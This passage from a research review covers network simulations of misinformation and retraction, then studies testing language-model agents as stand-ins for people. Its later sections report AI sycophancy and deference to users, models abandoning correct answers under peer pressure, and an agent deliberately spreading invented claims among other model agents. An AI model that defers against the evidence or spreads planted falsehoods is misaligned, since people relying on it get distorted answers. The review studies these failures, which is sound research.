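The explanations of continued influence so far all concern people who have received the retraction, but many people never do. *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2020) describes the case of Scott Reuben, an American anaesthesiologist who fabricated data in at least 21 articles on pain relief. Journals retracted them all. By 2014, other researchers were still regularly citing about half of them, and only a quarter of the citing articles clearly mentioned the retraction. Some of those researchers may have known about the fraud and forgotten it, but others had probably never heard of it.

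A modeller needs a network to simulate how false claims and corrections spread. The network consists of agents and links between those who communicate. An agent can hear the same claim from several neighbours and choose which of them to listen to, and it may receive a correction late or not at all.

A survey of average belief may not show whether a retraction failed to reach people or failed to persuade them. Suppose 100 people have heard that gas cylinders caused the warehouse fire, and the retraction reaches 60 of them. If belief returns to 0.30 among those 60 and stays at 0.71 among the other 40, the average is 0.46. The average would be the same if the retraction reached all 100 people and each person's belief fell only to 0.46. A better explanation of the fire might help people who have read the retraction and are still unsure, but it does nothing for the 40 who never saw it. Experiments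 on continued influence avoid this problem by showing the retraction to everyone in the correction group.

### Retractions that don't arrive

In the model by LaCroix and colleagues, an agent can be neutral, believe a false claim or know that the claim has been retracted. At the start, one agent believes the claim, one knows about the retraction and the rest are neutral. In each round, the program picks an agent at random and pairs it with one of its neighbours. A neutral agent paired with a believer adopts the false belief. A believer paired with an agent that knows about the retraction drops the belief at once, so the false claim never continues to influence an agent after a correction.

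The retraction never spreads to neutral agents. LaCroix and colleagues reason that people seldom tell someone who hasn't heard a claim that it is false. This rule gives the claim a large early advantage. If 100 agents are all linked to each other, there are 4,950 pairs, of which 98 would spread the claim at the start and only one would spread the retraction.

If agents never stop sharing what they know and a path of links connects everyone, the false belief always dies out eventually. Before that, it peaks at an average of 40% of agents in groups of 10 and 90% in groups of 1,000. But if agents lose interest in sharing after a while, false beliefs can last indefinitely. With 100 agents and a limit of 400 rounds, the retraction still replaces the claim. With a limit of 100 rounds, the claim spreads but the retraction doesn't, and with a limit of 25, neither spreads far.

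Delay can therefore make a retraction *more* effective. If the retraction starts when the other 99 agents all believe the claim, 99 of the 4,950 pairs would pass it on instead of one. An agent that shares it for 200 rounds then has a 98% chance of correcting at least one believer, compared with 4% if there were only ever one believer. But delay also leaves people misinformed for longer, and its benefit depends on the assumption that a correction can't protect people who haven't yet met the claim.

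A retraction works better when it comes from the agent that started the claim, because it can follow the same links and catch up with the claim. LaCroix and colleagues found this in small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long-range, and in networks with a few very well-connected agents. In the second type, however, they compared a well-connected originator with a newcomer that had fewer links. The agents in these simulations don't judge credibility, so the advantage comes only from how the retraction spreads.

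Retractions also spread more slowly when agents mostly talk within their own group. In one version of the model, with two groups of 50 agents each, any two agents had a 40% chance of being linked if they were in the same group and a 0.4% chance if they weren't. The average agent had about 20 contacts in its own group and 0.2 in the other. More false beliefs survived when the retraction started in a different group from the claim. Less extreme separation had little effect, and LaCroix and colleagues say they aren't sure why.

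### Echo chambers after a single message

An agent's contacts can also affect whether it believes what it hears. Fränken and Pilditch (2021) studied whether this influence could produce echo chambers, meaning clusters of linked agents that agree with each other, when every agent updates its belief only once. They placed 1,000 agents at random on a plane and linked each to its nearest neighbours. One agent tells its contacts whether it accepts or rejects a claim. Each contact updates its belief using a Bayesian model of source credibility, accepts or rejects the claim, and may tell its decision to contacts that have not yet declared theirs.

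Agents judge a source's expertise and trustworthiness by how many of their contacts agree with its message. If eight out of ten contacts believe that gas cylinders caused the fire, and all ten count equally, a source that repeats the claim scores 0.8 for both qualities and one that denies it scores 0.2. A retraction would therefore look unreliable to this agent even if it came from the fire investigator.

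Clusters formed in sparse networks and disappeared once each agent had links to about 15 to 20% of the population, or 150 to 200 others. They did not form when agents assigned credibility at random. Averaged over all 900 combinations of settings, 51.5% of an agent's contacts shared its view, compared with 49.8% in the random control. The difference is small partly because the average includes many dense networks and a third of the settings gave sources no influence.

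Fränken and Pilditch conclude that echo chambers don't require psychological biases or repeated conversations. The conclusion about repetition seems sound, but the one about bias is weaker because, under their published rule, a trusted message pushes agents further in the direction they already lean.

Later simulations with different rules also suggest that similarity between contacts matters. Chueca Del Cerro (2024), in *The power of social networks and social media's filter bubble*, found more polarization in networks of mostly like-minded contacts than in random ones, and more still when a simulated social media filter showed agents information that supported their views. In Malhotra (2026), *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, agents could replace their contacts, and they formed tighter clusters of opinion when they preferred similar contacts than when they chose at random.

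Malhotra also treats trust as a shared resource that is depleted when agents attend to misinformation and restored when they attend to credible content. When trust is low, credible content takes more effort to process, so agents turn to misinformation and trust falls further. The overall level of trust depended mainly on how fast it was repaired or damaged, while the choice of contacts determined whether the population split into clusters. In this model, putting people in touch with those who disagree would therefore not necessarily restore trust.

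### Warnings given in advance

If corrections arrive too late, people can instead be prepared before they meet a false claim. *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) simulates 1,000 citizens who search for each other's posts, form links with people they find credible and drop links with people they no longer find credible. Beliefs run from 0 to 1, the truth is 0.5, and citizens' initial beliefs are scattered around it. An honest broadcaster sends everyone the value 0.5. A biased one sends a higher value, which the paper gives as 0.75 in one place and 0.85 in another.

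Messages also contain cues that they may be misleading, such as inflammatory language. Training raises a citizen's sensitivity to these cues by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect wears off. Under the published formula, a citizen with medium sensitivity rejects a message with a cue value of 0.25 about 2% of the time before training and 14% just after. Trained citizens can also pass the training on to their contacts.

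Pilditch and colleagues compared training 60% of citizens at the start with training 20% in each of three sessions spread over the first ten rounds. When there was a biased broadcaster, training at the start kept more citizens near the truth, because citizens become harder to influence as their beliefs settle. A citizen whose beliefs are centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 finds broadcasts credible up to a value of 0.86. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit falls to 0.68 and the biased broadcaster can't influence the citizen. But a citizen who has settled at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reject the honest broadcaster's value of 0.5.

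The comparison isn't quite fair to gradual training, because the program draws a new random sample for each session and some citizens are trained more than once. Three sessions of 20% reach only about 49% of citizens on average, before any sharing between contacts. Some of the benefit of early training may therefore come from training more people.

Citizens in the simulation also rarely rejected true information, but this result depends heavily on what they believe at the start. A broadcaster's message carries stronger cues the further it is from what the average citizen believes, whether or not it is true. In this simulation, the average citizen starts close to the truth. If most citizens were already mistaken, the honest broadcaster's messages would carry the stronger cues, and training would make people more likely to reject the truth.

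Bruns and colleagues found that corrections after a misleading article worked slightly better than warnings before it. This is compatible with the simulation, because their participants read alone and had no time to settle into like-minded groups. The case for acting early therefore depends on what happens in the network.

### Agents that deceive

*Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model* (Douven and Hegselmann, 2021) includes agents who spread a falsehood on purpose. Agents listen to anyone whose opinion is within a threshold *ε* of their own, so the model has no fixed links. Truth-seekers average those opinions and then move a fraction *α* of the way towards the truth, which they observe directly. Free riders average opinions too but never look at the evidence. Campaigners state the same false value in every round.

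The main comparison has 50 truth-seekers, a truth of 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 and an *α* of 0.5. Douven and Hegselmann added up the truth-seekers' squared errors over 50 updates and averaged the totals over 1,000 runs:

| Community | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| No campaigners | 15.8 |
| 25 campaigners at 0.3 | 21.5 |
| 25 campaigners at 0.5 | 15.9 |
| 25 campaigners at 0.7 | 15.8 |

Only the falsehood closest to the truth did much damage. Truth-seekers soon got near the true value of 0.1, where campaigners at 0.5 or 0.7 were too far away to influence them. Campaigners at 0.3 stayed within range and kept the truth-seekers slightly but permanently wrong. The truth-seekers never adopted the campaigners' value, but settled at 0.15. This position is stable because the average of the 50 truth-seekers and 25 campaigners is then 0.20, and moving halfway from there to the truth brings the truth-seekers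 back to 0.15.

Free riders can extend the campaigners' reach. A free rider between the campaigners and the truth-seekers may listen to both, and can then pass the campaigners' influence on to truth-seekers who would otherwise ignore them. With 15 campaigners, a threshold of 0.3 and an *α* of 0.25, adding 50 free riders raised the error from 38.5 to 43.2. With the settings from the main comparison, the error rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

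Douven and Hegselmann then let agents adjust whom they trust. Each agent starts with its own threshold and repeatedly adopts the average threshold of those it listens to. Campaigners have a threshold of zero because they listen to nobody, so agents who listen to them become more selective. This removed the extra error caused by the campaigners at 0.3. In another example, with 25 truth-seekers, 20 free riders and 10 campaigners, nobody reached the exact truth when thresholds were fixed. When agents could adjust their thresholds, all the truth-seekers and most free riders reached it, but the remaining free riders adopted the falsehood. Douven and Hegselmann therefore do not recommend the strategy in general.

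They also point out that the same equations could describe scientists who have found the truth and refuse to abandon it. So the model is about stubbornness, and its agents cannot learn that a campaigner is dishonest.

In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026), fifty agents try to learn how honest each of them is by gossiping. One agent always lies and tries to convince the whole network that it is honest, although each lie has a 10% chance of being detected. The deceiver's propaganda worked and opinions became polarized when agents kept returning to familiar topics, but its influence collapsed when they chose topics at random. This collapse occurred in every type of network tested, from sparse rings to dense networks.

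This qualifies the earlier results about network structure, because changing what agents talked about was enough to defeat the deceiver however the agents were linked. Choosing topics at random may work less well outside the model. In the model, the topics are the agents themselves, so an agent choosing at random talks about the deceiver in only about one in 50 conversations. People can't reasonably give a pandemic so little attention just because someone is spreading falsehoods about it.

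### Can rational agents be collectively wrong?

Some of these modellers argue that a group can form badly mistaken beliefs even if every member is rational. They could attribute the mistakes to limited evidence, correlated sources or misplaced trust, but these explanations don't support the argument equally well.

Limited evidence alone can leave a network with a false belief. *Ignorance in Social Networks* describes a 2007 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which doctors choose between a familiar drug that helps half of patients and a new drug that is better. They use whichever drug they think is better, report their results honestly to their neighbours and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the new drug helps 60% of patients, but the doctors think the figure could also be 40%. Only one doctor leans towards the new drug, with a belief of 0.60 that it is better, and she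 tries it on ten patients. There is a 17% chance that four or fewer recover. If four do, her belief falls to 0.40 and she goes back to the familiar drug. Nobody is then using the new drug, so the network gets no further results that could correct the mistake.

Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results reached the truth faster than groups arranged in a ring, but were also more likely to settle on the worse drug. An unlucky result can discourage the whole group at once if everyone sees it. However, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) found that the advantage of sparse networks isn't robust. It is largest when evidence is scarcest, in small groups with few trials and a small difference between the drugs. In a 2025 review of the field, Zollman describes the relationship between network structure and belief as quite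 complex.

Correlated sources are a weaker basis for the argument. Suppose five neighbours tell the warehouse agent that gas cylinders caused the fire, but all five are repeating the same report. If the agent knows this, it counts them as one source and its belief rises from 0.30 to 0.71. If it takes them for five independent witnesses, its belief rises above 0.999. So the correlation causes overconfidence only when the agent fails to notice it, which is a case of misplaced trust. Participants in Madsen and colleagues' experiments did notice the correlation when told that the economists had attended the same school, but social media users often can't tell where their contacts got a story.

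A group with plenty of good evidence can still be misled if its members trust the wrong people. O'Connor and Weatherall modified Zollman's model in 2018 so that agents discount results from people whose beliefs differ from their own. Across all the settings they tried, agents agreed on the better drug in 40% of runs, agreed on the worse one in 10% and split permanently in 50%. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since the results depend on the settings. In a split group, some agents keep producing sound evidence for the better drug, but the others ignore it. *Ignorance in Social Networks* adds that discounting good evidence delays agreement even in groups that eventually reach it.

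These agents are probably not rational, though. They distrust a colleague's data because of her opinion about the drug, without checking whether her past data were accurate. Some agents in the other models also seem less than rational. Pilditch and colleagues use Bayes' theorem only to calculate how confident citizens are. The citizens' beliefs are a weighted average of the last five messages they accepted, in which the newest counts 25 times as much as the oldest if both are equally credible. Douven and Hegselmann's truth-seekers observe the truth exactly and still compromise with people who contradict it.

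So for agents who strictly follow Bayes' theorem and know how their sources are related, limited evidence is the main explanation for false beliefs. Misplaced trust may well cause more false beliefs in real networks, but simulations of it mostly show that a sensible-looking rule can mislead a group.

### Evidence from real groups

The four main models are simulations, and none of the papers that introduced them tests its predictions on a group of people. Pilditch and colleagues based the strength of the training in their model on experiments, but those experiments measured its effect on individuals.

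Memon, West and O'Connor (2026) later tested the retraction model against citation records in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* They reasoned that if retractions spread best among people who already know a claim, famous findings should be easier to retract than obscure ones. They matched 5,256 retracted papers with other papers from the same journal, year and discipline with the same number of citations at the time of the retraction. They then compared citations over the next five years.

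Highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction, but they had more to lose, so the percentage lost is a better test. Among papers cited before retraction, that percentage was also larger for more highly cited papers, but the only significant difference was between papers with 1 to 8 citations and those with more than 30 (*p* = .03). Retractions of highly cited papers also got more attention online. Memon and colleagues conclude that the data largely support the prediction.

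The results fit the model but don't show that retractions spread in the way it assumes. The retraction of a famous paper may get more news coverage, which the model doesn't include. Citations are also an imperfect measure of belief, since researchers sometimes cite a paper as an example of fraud. The study tested how widely known a finding was and didn't test whether delaying a retraction helps, so it gives journals no reason to wait.

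Douven and Hegselmann cite a group experiment as evidence that people learn from each other as well as from the world. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's estimates before answering again. The estimates became more alike and the students more confident, but the group was no more accurate. This result is consistent with people treating agreement as independent confirmation even when they have influenced each other.

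In the other experiment, Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search for the best solution to a complex problem while sharing their results through different networks. Groups did better in networks that spread information faster. Earlier simulations had suggested the opposite for such problems, because people in slower networks would explore more before settling on an answer. The task was different from Zollman's choice between two drugs and included no false claims or retractions, so the result doesn't refute his model, but it is a reason to be cautious about advising real groups to communicate less.

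## Language-model agents as stand-ins for people

A language-model agent is a simulated person whose answers come from a large language model. The model receives a description of the person, a message and a question, and writes what that person might reply. The network models described above turn a retraction into a number or a change of state, whereas a language-model agent responds to the retraction's wording, so the modeller doesn't have to set the strength of a detailed rebuttal by hand. In 2026, several teams used human data to test whether the model's answers change as a person's would.

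### Building an agent from a prompt

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, use a simple agent. They prompt a model with the date and country of a survey and a profile of one real respondent, covering demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people the respondent talks to. They instruct the model to answer only from that profile and to rate a claim, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, with a single number from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate). The agent has no memory, so it answers each question without reference to earlier ones.

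*POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users of the Chinese social network Weibo as agents with four layers of belief. An agent's identity never changes and its psychological tendencies hardly do, while its opinions about the event and its emotions shift with new messages. Some tendencies include initial beliefs. For example, a curiosity-seeking agent starts out thinking that "there must be undisclosed details behind this event", which presumably makes it hard to persuade with an official denial.

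The program stores past messages and ranks them by

score = *α* × e^(–*γ* × age) + (1 – *α*) × similarity

where similarity is how close a memory's meaning is to whatever the agent is dealing with, *γ* is how fast memories fade, and *α* sets the balance between the two. The language model then revises the agent's opinions using the retrieved memories and the new posts.

This formula could produce something like continued influence by itself. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.1 per hour. An agent read ten hours ago that gas cylinders caused the warehouse fire, and read the retraction two hours ago. Someone asks why the smoke was toxic, and the claim is closer to that question (0.9) than the retraction (0.6). The retraction scores 0.71 and the claim 0.63. If the same question is asked twenty hours later, the retraction scores 0.36 and the claim 0.47. If only the top memory goes into the prompt,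 the model gets the claim without its retraction and will probably answer as if the claim still stood. The retrieval account describes much the same failure in people. Here, though, the failure comes from the modeller's storage system, so a better language model wouldn't fix it.

A language model's answers are harder to trace than those of a written rule. The modeller can ask for reasons, but the reasons the model writes may not be what produced the answer. The agents that Zhang and colleagues built also follow some written rules, which make their emotions fade exponentially and move towards the neighbours' average.

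Researchers also use language models to study what the models themselves come to believe, where "belief" just means the answer a model gives. This is easy to confuse with imitating people. A model playing a 60-year-old from Leeds should say whatever that person would have said, true or not, while a model answering as itself should give the answer the evidence supports. A model that kept blaming the gas cylinders after a retraction would imitate many readers well but be a poor adviser.

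### Predicting where people stand

The most impressive result for imitation is in *BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), where Qwen2.5 14B predicted with 92.4% accuracy whether a person had judged a claim true or false. The researchers first trained the model on how different demographic groups answer the World Values Survey, then on people's judgments of claims. They tested it on data from a separate study that used the Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), a standard set of true and false news items.

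Very little of this accuracy may come from knowing about the person. Borah and colleagues also prompted seven models without training them, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4 Fast. With no information about the participant, the models' predictions on an earlier MIST study were right 88.9% of the time. Adding the best combination of demographics and typical group beliefs raised this to 90.9%. Most people probably agree about most MIST items, so a model can predict most answers from the item alone. The same additions helped more on PANDORA, a small dataset of rumours about news events, where they raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6%.

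Predictions were worse with demographics alone than with no profile. Adding the typical answers of a person's demographic group helped more than adding two of that person's own judgments of other claims, which is odd if the aim is to simulate individuals.

Predicting a position on a scale is harder. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, collected data from 391 people in the UK and simulated each of them with GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The study covered opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, rather than belief in false claims. When the models guessed people's initial stances from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the distribution wrong and produced too few strong opinions.

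In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families to simulate 341 participants rating statements about immigration and oil, some of them false. The highest correlation between a model's initial ratings and the participants' was 0.31. Most of the non-reasoning models chose the midpoint too often, as in the UK study, but the reasoning models most often chose "strongly disagree".

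Choi and colleagues studied how survey answers relate to each other. They simulated 1,571 respondents to three surveys on how much people believed certain false claims and how willing they were to share them.

| Survey | Belief–sharing correlation, people | Belief–sharing correlation, simulated | Variance in belief explained by profile, people | Variance in belief explained by profile, simulated |
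|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, public health | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| US, climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| South Korea, pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

The models' two answers matched because both followed closely from the same profile. The questions were in separate prompts, so neither answer could have influenced the other. People are less consistent. They sometimes share a claim because it is funny or shows whose side they are on, and a profile is a poor predictor of whether they believe it.

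Some of the gap arises because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of many models for each simulated respondent, which removes random variation, whereas each person answered once. But averaging doesn't explain why the simulated answers depended on the wrong parts of the profile. Facts about a person's discussion partners helped to predict real answers but made almost no difference to simulated ones. The simulated answers depended much more on attitudes such as trust in science, which are also what misinformation researchers write about most.

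### Predicting how a message changes people

Pohl and colleagues then got much better results by giving the models each person's actual initial stance and the three Reddit comments that person had read. Only Llama 3.3 70B showed a systematic lean. On a scale from –2 to 2, the average error for an individual ranged from 0.64 with Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 with Llama. GPT-5 Mini's errors nearly cancelled out, with an average difference of 0.01, but their average size was 0.82, so both measures are necessary. The newest or largest model wasn't reliably the best. Leaving out demographics and personality made no consistent difference, so most of the improvement came from the initial stance, which many people had kept.

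The simulated people also changed their beliefs more often than real people did, but by smaller amounts. Suppose a retraction lowers the belief of 20 readers in 100 by two points and does nothing to the other 80. A simulation that lowers the belief of 40 readers by one point gets the average right, but it leaves 60 readers unchanged instead of 80, and none of its readers drops by two points.

The models also could not predict which comments a person would find convincing. The average correlation between simulated and real rankings was between –0.04 and 0.02 for every model. This is partly because people disagreed so much, and perhaps nothing in a profile predicts such preferences. But each model ranked the comments in much the same way whichever person it was simulating, so it did not reproduce this disagreement either.

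In a simulation with several rounds, each round starts from the previous round's stances. Pohl and colleagues warn that the errors could compound, a risk they call simulation drift. They tested only one round, but when the models updated from initial stances they had generated themselves, all six models' final stances differed significantly from people's.

Proma and colleagues also found that models change their ratings too readily. After seeing other people's ratings, human participants tended to move towards them, with a correlation of 0.32 between the size of the gap in ratings and the size of the change. The average correlation for the six ordinary models was 0.47. Eleven of the 12 models conformed more than people did, while the other, Qwen3 4B, showed no relationship between the gap and the change. Together with the survey results, this is a problem for anyone building a simulated network,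 because models make little use of a description of someone's contacts but overreact to the contacts' opinions.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) offers the human comparison closest to source credibility. Its 522 participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and just under half of them also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline, from "inaccurate" to "accurate". Whether people saw these verdicts explained about 0.3% of the variation in their ratings (measured by partial *η*²), compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B. Partial *η*² also rises when answers vary less for other reasons, so Llama's ratings may not have shifted fifty times as far as people's. Even so, Llama would be a poor choice for estimating how much a warning label helps.

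All three models were better at predicting which combinations of headline, label and political group would produce large shifts, with correlations from 0.72 for Llama to 0.86 for GPT-5.2. People also rated headlines favouring their own side half a point higher than those favouring the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of this gap, Gemma 36% and Llama none of it.

The 92% accuracy is compatible with the failures because the models were predicting different things. Borah and colleagues had the models predict a reader's verdict on a claim, which often depends more on the claim than on the reader. Hoq and Weninger had them predict the effect of a label on a group. Pohl and colleagues had them predict how one person would react to a particular text, and the models did worst at this. The surveys suggest that this is because the models answer as if people's profiles contained most of what makes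 them differ, when they don't.

Hoq and Weninger cite replications by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects in published experiments but only 46 to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Misinformation researchers often want to know which correction works for whom, which is a question about interactions.

### Which sources models follow

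When models answer as themselves, they give a lot of weight to experts. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered. When nine experts all gave the wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16% for nine other language models and about the same for nine friends. In a second experiment, the models saw one expert and one other language model give opposite answers. They seldom changed their own answers (about 7% of the time on factual questions), but over 90% of those changes were towards the expert.

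Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude 5 models (Sonnet and Opus) on questions they normally got right. Each prompt attributed a wrong answer to some source. The models gave that answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy, and they usually sided with a reliable source against the user. They deferred to users about as much when only a private grader would see the answer, so the deference doesn't look like flattery.

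These responses are in the direction that the Bovens–Hartmann model requires, but they may not be the right size. Neither team varied expertise and trustworthiness separately, as Ecker and Antonio did with people, so an untrustworthy expert might still sway a language model more than he would sway a person.

Models that resist false claims also seem to accept fewer corrections. When Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had got wrong, paired with correct suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestions came from reliable sources, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions meant to make a model defer less to users also made it accept less from good sources. A simulated population that is hard to mislead may therefore be hard to correct because of the model the researcher picked.

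*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often four small open models (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) abandoned correct answers and fixed wrong ones after seeing other answers. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six invented peers and answered again. When the peers disagreed with each other, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and fixed 32.7% of their wrong ones. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, but fixed only 51.5% of their wrong ones when all six agreed on the right answer.

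When the peers were unanimous rather than divided, agreement with wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points and agreement with correct answers by 19. But this baseline exaggerates the difference, because three of the divided peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already had the most votes. When only the unanimous groups are compared, the gap is 11 points, and it doesn't appear in every model. Qwen2.5 7B almost always ended up agreeing with a unanimous group, whether it was right (98.2%) or wrong (95.5%). The questions that a model had first got wrong were probably also harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the peers gave no reasons, and that people don't respond well to corrections without reasons either.

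Calling one of the disagreeing peers a team leader or something similar raised the share of correct answers abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%, a smaller effect than that of unanimity. This doesn't really conflict with the strong effect of experts, since a job title is poor evidence that someone knows the answer.

### When support disappears

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave evidence to ten open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families and then withdrew it. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and scores 9, while A scores 7 and C scores 5. All the models chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B has priority, which leaves B as the right choice because of its score. The models answered correctly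 in only 46.7% of cases like this, where the right answer stayed the same. When the withdrawal made another candidate the right choice, they were correct 93.1% of the time.

In this task, the models dropped conclusions that still had support, which is nearly the opposite of what happens in continued influence experiments, where people hold on to a claim after its support has gone. If the police withdrew their report about gas cylinders but photographs showed burst cylinders in the ruins, an agent like this might well stop blaming the cylinders. When the models wrote out brief reasoning first, their accuracy in cases where the answer should stay the same rose to 74.5%. In another task, which involved tracking changing facts, the models did slightly worse when the answer should change (56.4%) than when it should stay the same (64.5%). Some of those errors could come from holding on to old answers,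 but the models had answered only 76.1% of the original questions correctly, so confusion is just as likely.

Models that grade other work offer a closer parallel. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a study by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which such models moved towards earlier scores they had seen, and an instruction to disregard those scores didn't remove the effect. This resembles continued influence because information the model should have set aside still affected the result. However, being told to disregard a score isn't the same as being told it was wrong. The effect also isn't universal, since another study found that these models often ignore a wrong reference answer.

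### False beliefs in groups with memory

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, studied what they call the Mandela effect in groups of models. The term usually refers to many people sharing the same false memory. One agent promotes an invented claim to five honest ones. All six exchange messages, keep private summaries of what they have learned and search a small simulated web. Honest agents that accept the claim publish articles supporting it, which other agents may then find. The researchers tested 540 claims about things that don't exist, each for ten rounds.

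| Model | Claims accepted when asked alone | Acceptance by honest agents after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

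The last column averages three network layouts. For individual layouts, acceptance ranged from 33.7% with Claude Opus 5 to 96.0% with Qwen3 32B. Accepting a plausible claim is fairly reasonable here, because every page that mentions the invented thing supports it. Accepting claims that the researchers classed as impossible is less reasonable, but the Qwen agents still accepted 82.4% of them.

Yu and colleagues also silenced the promoter after five rounds in tests with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found similar persistence with Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. They first measured how an agent's chance of accepting a weather forecast depended on how many of its ten peers had accepted it. Qwen agents had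 a 50% chance of accepting a plausible forecast when three expert peers had accepted it, but it took more than nine peers if they were unreliable. The researchers then put 30 agents in a network with some permanent believers. Once the whole group agreed, it kept agreeing after the researchers removed the permanent believers' influence.

Neither result shows continued influence, although both look like it, because a source that goes quiet hasn't retracted its claim. The Bayesian warehouse agent would also stay at 0.71 if its informant stopped talking. Agents in these groups also kept hearing from others who believed the claim, which would be a reason to stay convinced if those others had independent evidence.

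The corrections that Yu and colleagues tested are more relevant. Without any intervention, 84.4% of honest agents accepted the claim. Adding refutations to the simulated web reduced this to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. No model had accepted more than 9.1% of the claims when asked alone, so even the direct correction left acceptance well above that level. Acceptance was highest without a correction, lower with one and lowest when models were asked alone, which is the same order as in people. But the false articles were still online and agents kept searching, whereas readers of the warehouse story don't see the claim again after its retraction. Agents that had rejected the claim could have found it again and been persuaded, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a failure to use the correction.

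### The missing retraction experiment

Nobody appears to have run the standard retraction experiment on language-model agents alongside people. The human comparisons above involve opinions, headlines and labels, and the tests that withdraw or correct information have no human participants. An older study, *Large language models respond to influence like humans*, tested the related illusory truth effect in 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated people. Earlier exposure to a statement had the same pattern of effects in both groups, though the simulated results varied more from statement to statement.

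The missing experiment would be easy to run with agents. Researchers could give them the four versions of each story that Prike and colleagues used, with the claim, the correction, both or neither, and score their answers to inference questions as they score people's. The stories would have to be new, because the warehouse fire story has been in print since 1988 and a model trained on accounts of the experiment could show continued influence by reproducing the published finding.

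How the agents remember the story would also matter. One group could answer with the entire story in the prompt, and another with only their own summary of it. If only the summary group relied on the retracted claim, the likely cause would be that their summaries had lost the retraction, which is close to the retrieval account. If agents with the full story relied on the claim, forgetting couldn't explain it. Even then, the model might be following its profile or imitating a careless reader, so the researchers would need to run the same stories without a persona.

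## When a simulation counts as matching the experiments

Researchers who ran that retraction experiment on both agents and people would still have to decide how similar the results must be to count as a match. There is no agreed standard, but modellers usually mean one of four things. The easiest to achieve is the right direction, which means that agents, like people, believe the claim most if they heard only the claim, less if they also heard a retraction, and least if they never heard the claim. The effects are the right size if the gaps between those groups are about as large as in people. They have the right pattern if the gaps also grow and shrink as people's do when the experimenter changes something, such as the retractor's trustworthiness. The hardest is to correctly predict new results, which the modeller didn't use to build or tune the model.

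Matching the direction of the experimental effect proves very little, because even the crude half-step agent in the warehouse example gets the order right. Matching the size of the effect is also a weak test. The two main meta-analyses differ at least sevenfold on how much influence the misinformation retains, so a modeller can find a published figure close to almost any result.

Many simulations match people on one measure but not another. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 simulations that use language-model agents. In one of them, agents copied an early like or dislike of a Reddit comment, as people do, but more strongly. The best-fitting ACT-R simulation had small errors across Ecker and Antonio's six source conditions but no significant correlation with people's beliefs.

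### Averages and individuals

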